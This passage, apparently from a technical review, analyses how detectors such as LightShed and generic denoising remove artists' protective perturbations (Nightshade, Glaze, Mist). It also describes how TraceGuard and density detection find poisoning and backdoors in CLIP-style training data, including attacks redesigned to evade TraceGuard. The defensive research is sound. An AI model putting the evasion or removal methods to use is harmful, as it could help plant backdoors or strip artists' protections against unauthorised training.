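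Martin and colleagues also write that LightShed is built on the assumption that perturbations have lower entropy than the pictures they alter. This is compatible with the decision rule because the two involve different comparisons. A perturbation is more regular than a picture, so a network can learn to reconstruct it, but more varied than the nearly blank output that an untreated picture should produce.

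If the image exceeds the threshold, LightShed subtracts the estimate:

cleaned image = x − R(x)

### What the detection figures mean for a billion images

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed has a 99.98% detection rate for Nightshade. At that rate, it would miss an average of 0.06 out of 300 poisoned dog pictures, while the CLIP-score filter that Shan and colleagues tested would miss 159.

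LightShed's measured false positive rate is zero, but a finite test can't establish that the true rate is zero, so LightShed might still flag some of a billion clean images. If the true rate is f, the probability that n clean images all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A test of n clean images with no false alarms therefore rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates.

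The recall figure is a clue to n. If 99.98% comes from a single test and is rounded to two decimal places, LightShed missed between 0.015% and 0.025% of the poisons. The test must then have included at least 4,000 poisoned images, because one miss in a smaller set would exceed 0.025%. The table shows what would follow if the number of clean test images was similar, and compares this with a larger test and with the CLIP-score filter.

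| Filter and assumption | False positive rate | Clean images flagged in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| LightShed, as measured | 0 | 0 |
| LightShed, upper limit with 4,000 clean test images | 0.075% | 750,000 |
| LightShed, upper limit with 100,000 clean test images | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| CLIP-score filter in Shan and colleagues' test | 10% | 100 million |

Losing even 750,000 images to false alarms would be tolerable. If the billion images also included a million Nightshade pictures, LightShed would catch about 999,800 of them, and 57% of the images it flagged would be poisons, compared with about 0.5% of those flagged by the CLIP-score filter.

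The choice of clean images matters more than their number. Pleimling and colleagues note that LightShed used LAION-Aesthetic, whose pictures were selected for visual appeal. A general web crawl also contains scanned prints, grainy night photographs and screenshots compressed several times. These may contain fine patterns unrelated to Nightshade, so the false positive rate on attractive pictures is weak evidence of the rate on these images.

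### Glaze, Mist and unfamiliar noise

Foerster and colleagues say that a single LightShed model can recognise images from several protection tools, and they demonstrate the method on Glaze as well as Nightshade. Martin and colleagues tested the detector without retraining it or changing its threshold. They added several kinds of noise, including perturbations derived from Glaze and Nightshade, to a clean reference image. To control where the noise appeared and how strong it was, they used six mask patterns, each at eight levels of lightness, which gave 48 combinations for each kind of noise.

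| Noise added to the image | Average entropy of LightShed's reconstruction | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From Nightshade | 1.27 | 94% |
| From Glaze | 0.91 | 50% |
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 2.46 | 100% |
| Gaussian (plain random) noise | 2.42 | 77% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged twofold | 0.16 | 42% |
| Gaussian noise enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0% |

The 50% for Glaze was measured on masked perturbations, many of them heavily faded, so it probably understates the detection rate for fully Glazed artworks. At the lowest lightness, LightShed flagged only 31% of images across all kinds of noise. The comparison between tools is more informative and suggests that Glaze leaves a weaker trace than Nightshade. An artist who applies both tools for more protection also adds more perturbation for LightShed to detect.

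LightShed flagged Gaussian noise in 77% of cases, although no protection tool had produced it. The detector therefore responds to more than the patterns left by particular tools. This could help it catch tools it wasn't trained on, but it could also cause false positives on noisy pictures that were never protected. The 77% figure can't be applied directly to a web crawl, because the noise may not match the strength of the grain in real photographs.

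Martin and colleagues also designed an irregular perturbation that varied at random from image to image, with fine noise in textured areas such as leaves and coarser noise in flat areas such as sky. LightShed detected it less often than the Nightshade noise but more often than the Glaze noise, so extra randomness alone was evidently not enough to hide it. LightShed did not detect the coarse Gaussian noise, which suggests that it has more trouble detecting slow changes across large areas than fine ones. Nobody tested whether either kind of noise would disrupt a generator's training, so neither is known to work as a replacement for Nightshade.

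### Whether subtraction repairs the image

Detecting a perturbation is easier than removing it. A detector needs only enough of the pattern to exceed a threshold, while removal requires an accurate value at every pixel. The first-order approximation used earlier for Nightshade shows what an imperfect estimate leaves behind:

E(s + δ − R(s + δ)) ≈ E(s) + J_E (δ − R(s + δ))

The remaining shift in the image's features depends on the part of the perturbation that LightShed failed to estimate. In the earlier toy example, Nightshade moved the dog's features from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 1), close to the cat's (0, 3, 2). If LightShed recovers 90% of δ at every pixel, a tenth of the shift remains and the features return to (3.7, 1.2, 0.1), very close to the dog's original features. Real errors won't be so evenly spread, and a small error could matter more if the encoder is especially sensitive to changes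 in that direction.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removes the poison from Nightshade images. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, says the cleaned images can be used for training again. No independent group appears to have published the strictest test, which is to train a generator on cleaned Nightshade pictures of dogs and see whether it still draws dogs.

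Pleimling and colleagues ran a comparable test for Mist, and LightShed did badly. They divided 100 pictures of cats into 20 groups of five and used textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion a new word from each group. Some groups were unprotected, some were protected with Mist, and some were protected and then put through a removal method. The team used a version of LightShed that its developers had already trained on Mist. Fifteen people then compared the generated cats in pairs, with three judging each pair. In more than 85% of cases, they preferred images generated from unprotected pictures to images generated from pictures LightShed had cleaned, both for quality and for how well the image showed a cat.

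Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist, but their study supports a narrower conclusion. People showed no significant preference for clean results over results from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. If Mist did no measurable harm in this test, the test can't show whether LightShed removed it. LightShed's processing may itself have damaged the pictures. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs shared among five conditions, or about 20 pairs each. Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both LightShed and this study, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

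### Removing perturbations without learning them

Other methods don't need examples from the protection tool. IMPRESS, from 2023, starts from the observation that a generator's autoencoder can usually encode and decode a natural picture with little change, while a protected picture comes back more distorted. As Martin and colleagues describe it, IMPRESS searches for an image that stays close to the protected one and also survives this round trip. In simplified form, it minimises

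‖x − x_p‖² + β · ‖D(E(x)) − x‖²

where x_p is the protected picture, E and D are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and β sets the balance between the two aims. It partly suppressed perturbations like Glaze's. The Glaze team disputed how well it worked in practice.

Noisy Upscaling, a simpler method, adds Gaussian noise to the protected picture and then runs Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that enlarges images. Robert Hönig and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (ICLR 2025). The upscaler's developers trained it on noisy images, so it removes the added noise and much of the perturbation with it. Without the added noise, the upscaler leaves the perturbation in place.

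Martin and colleagues report that in some cases people couldn't reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. The method worked best on flat, evenly coloured art and less well on heavily textured work, where the perturbation is harder to separate from the picture. The same tool at the same setting would therefore give less lasting protection to an illustrator with a clean cartoon style than to a painter with rough brushwork.

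Pleimling and colleagues simplified removal further in February 2026 by giving protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models with a prompt such as "Denoise this image". An open model such as FLUX encodes the picture, mixes its latent with random noise, and then denoises it, guided by the prompt. A strength setting controls the amount of noise. More noise destroys more of the perturbation, but also more of the original picture. The procedure used no knowledge of the protection, yet it weakened or removed six different schemes, including face protection and several watermarks.

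LightShed's main test on art used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth, and a CLIP classifier then classified the generated pictures by style.

| Training pictures | Van Gogh was CLIP's first guess | Van Gogh was among its top three |
|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT, a specialised method | 0.7% | 48.2% |
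| Cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

The rise from 1.3% to 74.6% is large, but CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only one picture in 25. Without the same measurement for unprotected paintings, it's hard to tell how complete the recovery was. Stable Diffusion had also been trained on Van Gogh's work before the fine-tuning, so an obscure artist would be a harder test.

FLUX redrew the paintings as it cleaned them, leaving them less like the originals than the protected versions were. On structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the protected paintings scored 0.81 and FLUX's versions 0.43. This may not matter to a style mimic, who only needs the fine-tuned model to learn the style. In the cat experiment, people judged the results from pictures cleaned by GPT-4o to be better cats than the results from clean pictures in more than 80% of comparisons. But an "improved" version of an artist's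 work could lose some of the traits that the mimic wants to copy.

These methods need more computation per image than LightShed. Redrawing 20 pictures for a fine-tuning run still takes little time, and anyone with access to a commercial image service can do it, so a mimic who has chosen an artist can skip detection and clean every picture. Passing a billion web images through a model with 12 billion parameters, as FLUX has, would be extremely expensive, so a base-model developer first needs a detector that uses little computation to pick out the suspicious images.

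### Glaze's updates

According to the Glaze project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 includes changes "to resist a new attack". *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing Glaze's perturbations, links this update to the Glaze team's statements on Noisy Upscaling and the purification method DiffPure. It reports resistance to such attacks as the team's claim. The team also objected that both methods lower the quality of the artwork, and Wu and colleagues later found that DiffPure damages clean pictures.

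*GLEAN* trained a network to isolate and remove the perturbation, much as LightShed does. It used pictures treated with version 2.1 and reported promising results. This doesn't contradict the team's claim, because a perturbation can withstand added noise and still be regular enough for a network to learn. But it's still unclear whether the update prevents this kind of removal. The announcement of version 2.2 mentions support for newer Nvidia graphics cards but no further change to the protection.

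An update to the perturbation tool helps only pictures that an artist treats after its release. The developers of a removal tool can download the new version immediately and use it to make new training examples, while copies of older artworks remain online with the old perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues point out that the defender gets one chance to protect an image.

LightShed also tests building the removal step into the protection, so that the optimiser searches for a perturbation that survives it. This failed for both tools tested. With a tool that protects faces, the protection survived removal in only 17% of a small set of 17 images. With a tool that marks training pictures so that their owner can trace them, detection of the mark still fell from 99% to zero. These results are discouraging for Glaze, but neither tool protects artistic style, so they don't rule out a better version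 of it.

The team considers low-frequency changes the most promising direction, which is consistent with LightShed's failure to detect coarse noise. VINE, a watermark of this kind, remained detectable in 88% of images after FLUX redrew them. But VINE's changes were concentrated near the borders, and cropping 0.7% off the image cut detection to 7%.

### Discarding, cleaning and deterrence

Shan and colleagues argue that a detectable perturbation can serve as a do-not-train notice, but this depends on trainers discarding the pictures rather than cleaning them.

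Developers of base models have good reason to discard the pictures they detect rather than clean them. A million Nightshade pictures would be only 0.1% of a billion, a small loss for developers who already filter heavily, and a badly cleaned picture could still be a poison. The case for cleaning is stronger if the developer wants the kind of picture that artists protect, such as professional fantasy illustration. Someone copying one artist's style needs that artist's pictures, so discarding them isn't a useful option. The opt-out argument therefore works fairly well for Nightshade but hardly at all for Glaze, which is meant to prevent that kind of copying.

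In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), LightShed's developers say the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". An artist who trusts Glaze may post work that they would otherwise have kept offline or shown only at low resolution. Phillip Rieger, one of the developers, told Fast Company Middle East that the team had informed the makers of the tools about the weaknesses and hadn't intended a real attack. LightShed's project page offers the code by email request, for research only. That limits casual misuse, but a company with its own engineers could build a similar detector from the published method.

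The Nightshade team responds that the tool is meant as a deterrent. It doesn't have to be unbreakable if it makes unauthorised training expensive enough that asking artists for permission becomes more attractive. Trainers who ignore Nightshade risk damaging their model, which isn't a risk with an ordinary opt-out notice.

The strength of the deterrent depends on how much it costs to avoid that damage. Suppose a LightShed-style detector takes a hundredth of a second per image. Checking a billion images would then take about 2,800 GPU hours. At $4 an hour, the rate implied by Shan and colleagues' estimate for the first Stable Diffusion, that is about $11,000, compared with $600,000 for training the model. Building and maintaining the detector would cost more, but a large developer could easily afford it, and paying thousands of artists for licences would probably cost far more.

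The uncertainty may deter a developer more than the price. A detector that works on today's Nightshade might miss a later version or an unknown tool, and the developer would learn this only after training. But damage occurs only if the detector misses enough poisoned pictures of the same concept, and keeping an earlier copy of the model limits it.

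## TraceGuard: looking for patterns across the whole dataset

LightShed can detect a perturbation in a single image because its developers had the tools that produce such perturbations. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, needs no examples of the attack. It compares all the image-caption pairs in a dataset and removes those whose images and captions relate to the rest in unusual ways.

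### Why an effective poison may leave a pattern

Each poisoned pair can look normal on its own, but an attack works only if many pairs push the model in the same direction. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide most other properties of the poisons, but can't remove this shared push without weakening the attack.

They analyse the push in a single linear layer of the model. Write g for the gradient that one example produces in that layer, u for the layer's input and e for the error signal at its output. For two examples i and j,

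gᵢ · gⱼ = (uᵢ · uⱼ) × (eᵢ · eⱼ)

The left side is large when both examples change the layer's weights in the same way, which requires similar inputs and similar errors. Poisons with the same aim tend to have similar errors because they push the output towards the same target. A defender can therefore look for examples with similar inputs, which the model represents in similar ways, and for phrases that recur in their captions.

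The defender has not yet trained the model, so TraceGuard uses the vectors of a public one, CLIP ViT-B/32, which LAION also used for filtering. This substitution is the weakest step in the argument. The derivation suggests that effective poisons share a pattern in the model under attack, but it doesn't show that the pattern will also appear in CLIP's vectors, which Li and colleagues treat as a prediction to test.

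TraceGuard tested weakened versions of five attacks, keeping the number of poisons constant, and compared the poisons with clean pairs. As the attacks became more effective, the poisons moved further from the clean pairs on TraceGuard's features, but their CLIP scores hardly differed from those of clean pairs.

### The six features

Most of TraceGuard's features depend on a pair's neighbours, which are the ten pairs with the most similar images and the ten with the most similar captions.

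| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar a pair's caption is to the captions of the most similar images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | How similar a pair's image is to the images with the most similar captions | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar images and then to similar captions leads to different pairs from moving in the opposite order | High |
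| Image-text support gap | How much similarity is lost when the same neighbours are compared by caption instead of by image, or the reverse | High |
| Text-span frequency | How common the caption's most common short phrase is in the dataset | High |
| Text-span erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises when one phrase is deleted from the caption | High |

Image-to-text support for pair i is

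S(i) = (1/k) · Σ sim(tᵢ, tⱼ)

The sum runs over the k pairs j whose images are most similar to image i, and sim is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of captions tᵢ and tⱼ. Text-to-image support swaps the roles of images and captions.

The example below uses three neighbours instead of ten. It compares the clean photograph of the sleeping dog with a mislabelled pair that has the same caption but shows a cat.

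| Image captioned "brown dog asleep on sofa" | Captions of the three most similar images | Similarity to the pair's own caption | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "dog on couch", "sleeping puppy", "lazy Sunday with Rex" | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cat | "cat on couch", "sleeping kitten", "our cat Minka" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4 |

If each photograph has an average similarity of 0.8 to its neighbours' images, the gap in this direction is 0.1 for the dog and 0.4 for the cat. Deleting "brown dog" from the cat's caption leaves "asleep on sofa", which fits the neighbours' captions better and might raise the support to 0.5, an erasure gain of 0.1. Neighbour disagreement is also high for the cat, because its image's neighbours are other cats and its caption's neighbours are dogs.

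This works less well if the poisons are one another's neighbours. Suppose an update contains 100 clean cat pictures and 300 cat pictures captioned as dogs. About three quarters of a poison's image neighbours would also have dog captions, so its support could look normal. The clean dog pictures could instead have low text-to-image support, because most images with similar captions would show cats. TraceGuard therefore has to combine several features.

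### Choosing what to remove

TraceGuard converts each feature into a ranking of the whole dataset, because the raw values have different scales. An average of all six ranks could hide a pair that is extreme on only one feature, so Li and colleagues build five rankings:

- the two support features combined
- the higher of a pair's ranks for erasure gain and phrase frequency
- the higher of its ranks for erasure gain and support gap
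- neighbour disagreement alone
- the highest of its six ranks

Each pair gets a point for every ranking that places it in the top 10%, up to five points. TraceGuard then selects one ranking as its base, generally the one whose top pairs have the most points.

To decide how far down this ranking to cut, it tries fixed shares of the dataset from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average number of points above the cut minus the average below it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the highest value of

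p × (c − 2)

Suppose the top 1% has a contrast of 4, the top 5% a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% a contrast of 2.5. The values are 0.02, 0.075 and 0.05, so TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 5%. If no share reaches the required contrast, it selects the top 1%.

The provisional set can still include unusual clean pairs and miss poisons further down. TraceGuard therefore searches the set for recurring phrases that are rare in the dataset, and treats all pairs containing them as an alternative set. Another possible alternative is a small group at the top of a ranking whose feature values are far more extreme than those just below. TraceGuard removes the alternative with the most contrast, or the provisional set if no alternative has enough. For MP-Nav, these steps raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

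### Results on 19 attacks

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. On average, the CLIP-score filter removed 36.5% of the poisons and 4.6% of the clean pairs, and VDC, which checks pairs with a vision-language model, removed 46.9% and 23.0%. TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poisons in every configuration, but the share of clean pairs it removed ranged from zero to 16.2%.

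The measure of attack success after training on the filtered data was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. One of the 17 provides little evidence about the filter, because that attack had a success rate of only 0.02% without any defence.

TraceGuard reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++, a more recent backdoor attack on CLIP, from about 89% to 4%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs left it at 89%, so discarding data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

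Precision is still low when poisons are rare. The reported rates for BadCLIP++ imply about 300 poisons in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. TraceGuard removed about 5,000 pairs, so only 6% of them were poisons.

High recall also doesn't guarantee a safe model. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons planted by ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through captions, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93% to 94%. In a separate experiment, removing every poison cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working. As with Nightshade and the CLIP-score filter, the number of poisons that survive matters more than the share removed.

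Filtering lowered normal performance by 18.8 percentage points for the Shadowcast dataset and 14.2 for MP-Nav. Removing only the poisons led to similar losses, so the drop doesn't seem to come from clean pairs removed by mistake. The model had apparently also learned something useful from the poisoned pairs.

### Informed attackers, rare poisons and clean data

Li and colleagues also redesigned three attacks with full knowledge of TraceGuard. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard still found every poison when they varied the wording. Altering the images to hide the pattern cut the attacks' success rates to below 10% even without a filter, which supports the idea that hiding poisons makes them less effective.

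The third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, is a counterexample, because it shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid detection and keep the attack working. One change to the attack reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 13%. Without a filter, the average success rate went from 26% to 34%, though it varied widely between training runs. After filtering, the altered attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original.

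TraceGuard can also miss an attack that isn't designed to evade it. When the team varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter removed 10% of each dataset but found none of the poison at the four non-zero rates tested below 5%. Yet in the main test it had found every poison at a rate of about 0.3%. The later test used new samples, so detection seems to depend heavily on which other pairs are present.

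TraceGuard had a similar problem when one dataset contained a mixture of attacks. It found at least 90% of the poisons from each of three attacks, but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++.

On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from single sources and 20% from a mixture of four. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of those from the COCO validation set. A developer who merges datasets could lose much more of one source than another even without an attack. TraceGuard always selects something to remove, so a removal isn't evidence that a dataset contains poison.

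### Whether it would catch Nightshade

Li and colleagues did not test Nightshade or any image generator. Eight of their configurations attack models that match images with text, nine attack vision-language models, and two attack image encoders. Any conclusion about Nightshade therefore has to be based on how TraceGuard and Nightshade work.

TraceGuard would probably have little to detect. Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade's perturbation affects CLIP much less than the generator. If so, the altered photograph of the sleeping dog should still have a CLIP vector close to those of ordinary dog pictures. Those pictures' captions also mention dogs, so the photograph's support would stay near the clean version's 0.7. Searching from its caption also finds pictures of dogs, so neighbour disagreement should be low.

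The captions also provide little evidence of poisoning. Nightshade uses real captions about the target concept, and "dog" is much rarer than the stock phrases in web captions, so the attack would hardly affect phrase frequency. Shan and colleagues' own frequency test usually missed the poisons. If TraceGuard did flag "dog" as suspicious, it might remove every pair containing the word, including clean ones.

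Some Nightshade pairs might still be detectable, since the CLIP-score filter caught nearly half of them. But a slightly weaker match with the caption doesn't necessarily change which pictures are nearest.

In Li and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard's recall depended heavily on the choice of encoder. On Shadowcast, whose pairs also look plausible, recall fell from 100% to 2% or 3% with two other versions of CLIP. On BadCLIP++, it was 100% with one alternative version and 1% with another. If results vary this much between similar encoders, there is little reason to expect CLIP to reveal a pattern that exists mainly in a generator's latents.

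A developer could replace CLIP's image vectors with features from the generator. A dog photograph with a cat-like latent might then have neighbours with cat captions, which would lower its support. Nobody appears to have tried this. But the closest latents might belong to pictures with similar colours and layout rather than the same subject, so features from inside a trained denoiser could work better.

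Shan and colleagues' gradient check came closer to measuring the push that a poison gives the model during training. When 1% of the data was poisoned, it caught less than 32% of Nightshade's poisons at a false positive rate of 10%. But the check looked for outliers, and a search for groups of similar gradients would be a fairer test of Li and colleagues' theory.

TraceGuard is more likely to work against the basic captioner attack, which leaves a cat picture with a dog caption and barely affects other encoders. If the attacker also misleads CLIP, the neighbours become unreliable too. Silent Branding leaves even fewer signs for TraceGuard to detect, because its captions are unchanged and its logos are small.

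### Density detection and the birthday cake

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also use neighbours, but look for isolated images instead of disagreements between images and captions. They studied backdoors in CLIP, such as a small black-and-white patch that makes the model match any picture containing it to "banana". Poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough for the patch to work every time.

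Their method first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. The model learns to place all images containing the patch close together, far from the clean images. The method then compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poisoned image's closest neighbours are usually distant clean images.

One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, is

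SLOF(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of d(q) / d(o)

Here d(x) is the distance from x to its own k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually set to 16. If d is 3 for an image and for all its neighbours, the score is 1. If d is 6 for a poisoned image and 3 for its neighbours, the score is 2, which means the image is unusually isolated.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, this score ranked a random poison above a random clean pair at least 97% of the time in all ten attacks tested. Removing the top 10% of pairs by a related score and retraining cut the success rate of the patch attack from 100% to zero, with little loss of normal accuracy. The method was less reliable with another encoder, ViT-B/16. With that encoder, the score ranked the poison higher only 71% of the time when the attacker limited the patch to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas.

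Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. A group of similar pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon" was among the highest-scoring images. The group appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset.

The team suspected that this repetition had created an accidental backdoor, so they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. Their pattern worked on 92% of test pictures with their own model. In a similar search on a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger version of the dataset, they found a pattern that worked on 99%. Two searches for a "great white shark" pattern produced patterns that worked on only 45% and 13%, so the cake result is unlikely to come from the search method alone.

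If the cake caption describes its picture, the pair should pass a CLIP-score filter, and each copy looks harmless. The case is good evidence that repetition can affect a model even when every pair is plausible. It also shows that a pattern found by a dataset-wide filter isn't proof of malice, because nobody seems to have planted the cake images.

Huang and colleagues' density detection method performed much worse in Li and colleagues' comparison than in the original paper. It caught an average of only 7% of poisons, including 5% in a kind of patch attack that it had originally detected almost perfectly. This may be because the method depends on a model that has already learned the trigger, which would make it sensitive to how that model was trained.

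Density detection is also unlikely to expose Nightshade in its current form. Nightshade pairs would mostly look like dogs with dog captions to a CLIP model trained on them, and the poisons share no patch that would separate them from other pictures.

### Cost at billions of pairs

TraceGuard has to find neighbours across the whole dataset. For a billion image-text pairs, checking every pair against every other would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. For datasets above 30,000 pairs, TraceGuard therefore uses an approximate search that examines only promising candidates. Storing CLIP's image and text vectors for a billion pairs would take about 2 terabytes, at 512 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, not counting the search index.

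The largest dataset in Li and colleagues' timing tests had 591,753 pairs. On a machine with six Nvidia H100 graphics cards, computing the vectors and initial scores took 79 to 107 minutes, and the later stages took 111 to 128 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, a billion pairs would take the same machine seven to nine months. That is up to 40,000 GPU hours, about a quarter of Shan and colleagues' estimate for training the first Stable Diffusion. In the tests, the time for the later stages grew more slowly than the dataset, so the total could be lower, but nobody has measured it anywhere near this scale.

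Huang and colleagues' scoring needs less computation because it compares each image only with a random batch. Scoring 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, so a billion pairs would take about 430 GPU hours at the same rate. That excludes training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU hours for the 2.3 million pairs and would likewise take more than 43,000 for a billion.

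Splitting the data into parts would make TraceGuard easier to run but could hide the pattern. If 12,500 dragon poisons were spread at random across 600 million pairs, a part with 600,000 pairs would contain only 12 or 13. Grouping pairs by subject would keep the poisons together, but "dragon" would then be a common phrase within its group and no longer look suspicious.

Continued training avoids most of these problems. The measured steps took less than an hour in total for datasets of about 100,000 pairs, so a developer could run TraceGuard, or a version based on the generator's own features, before every update of that size.
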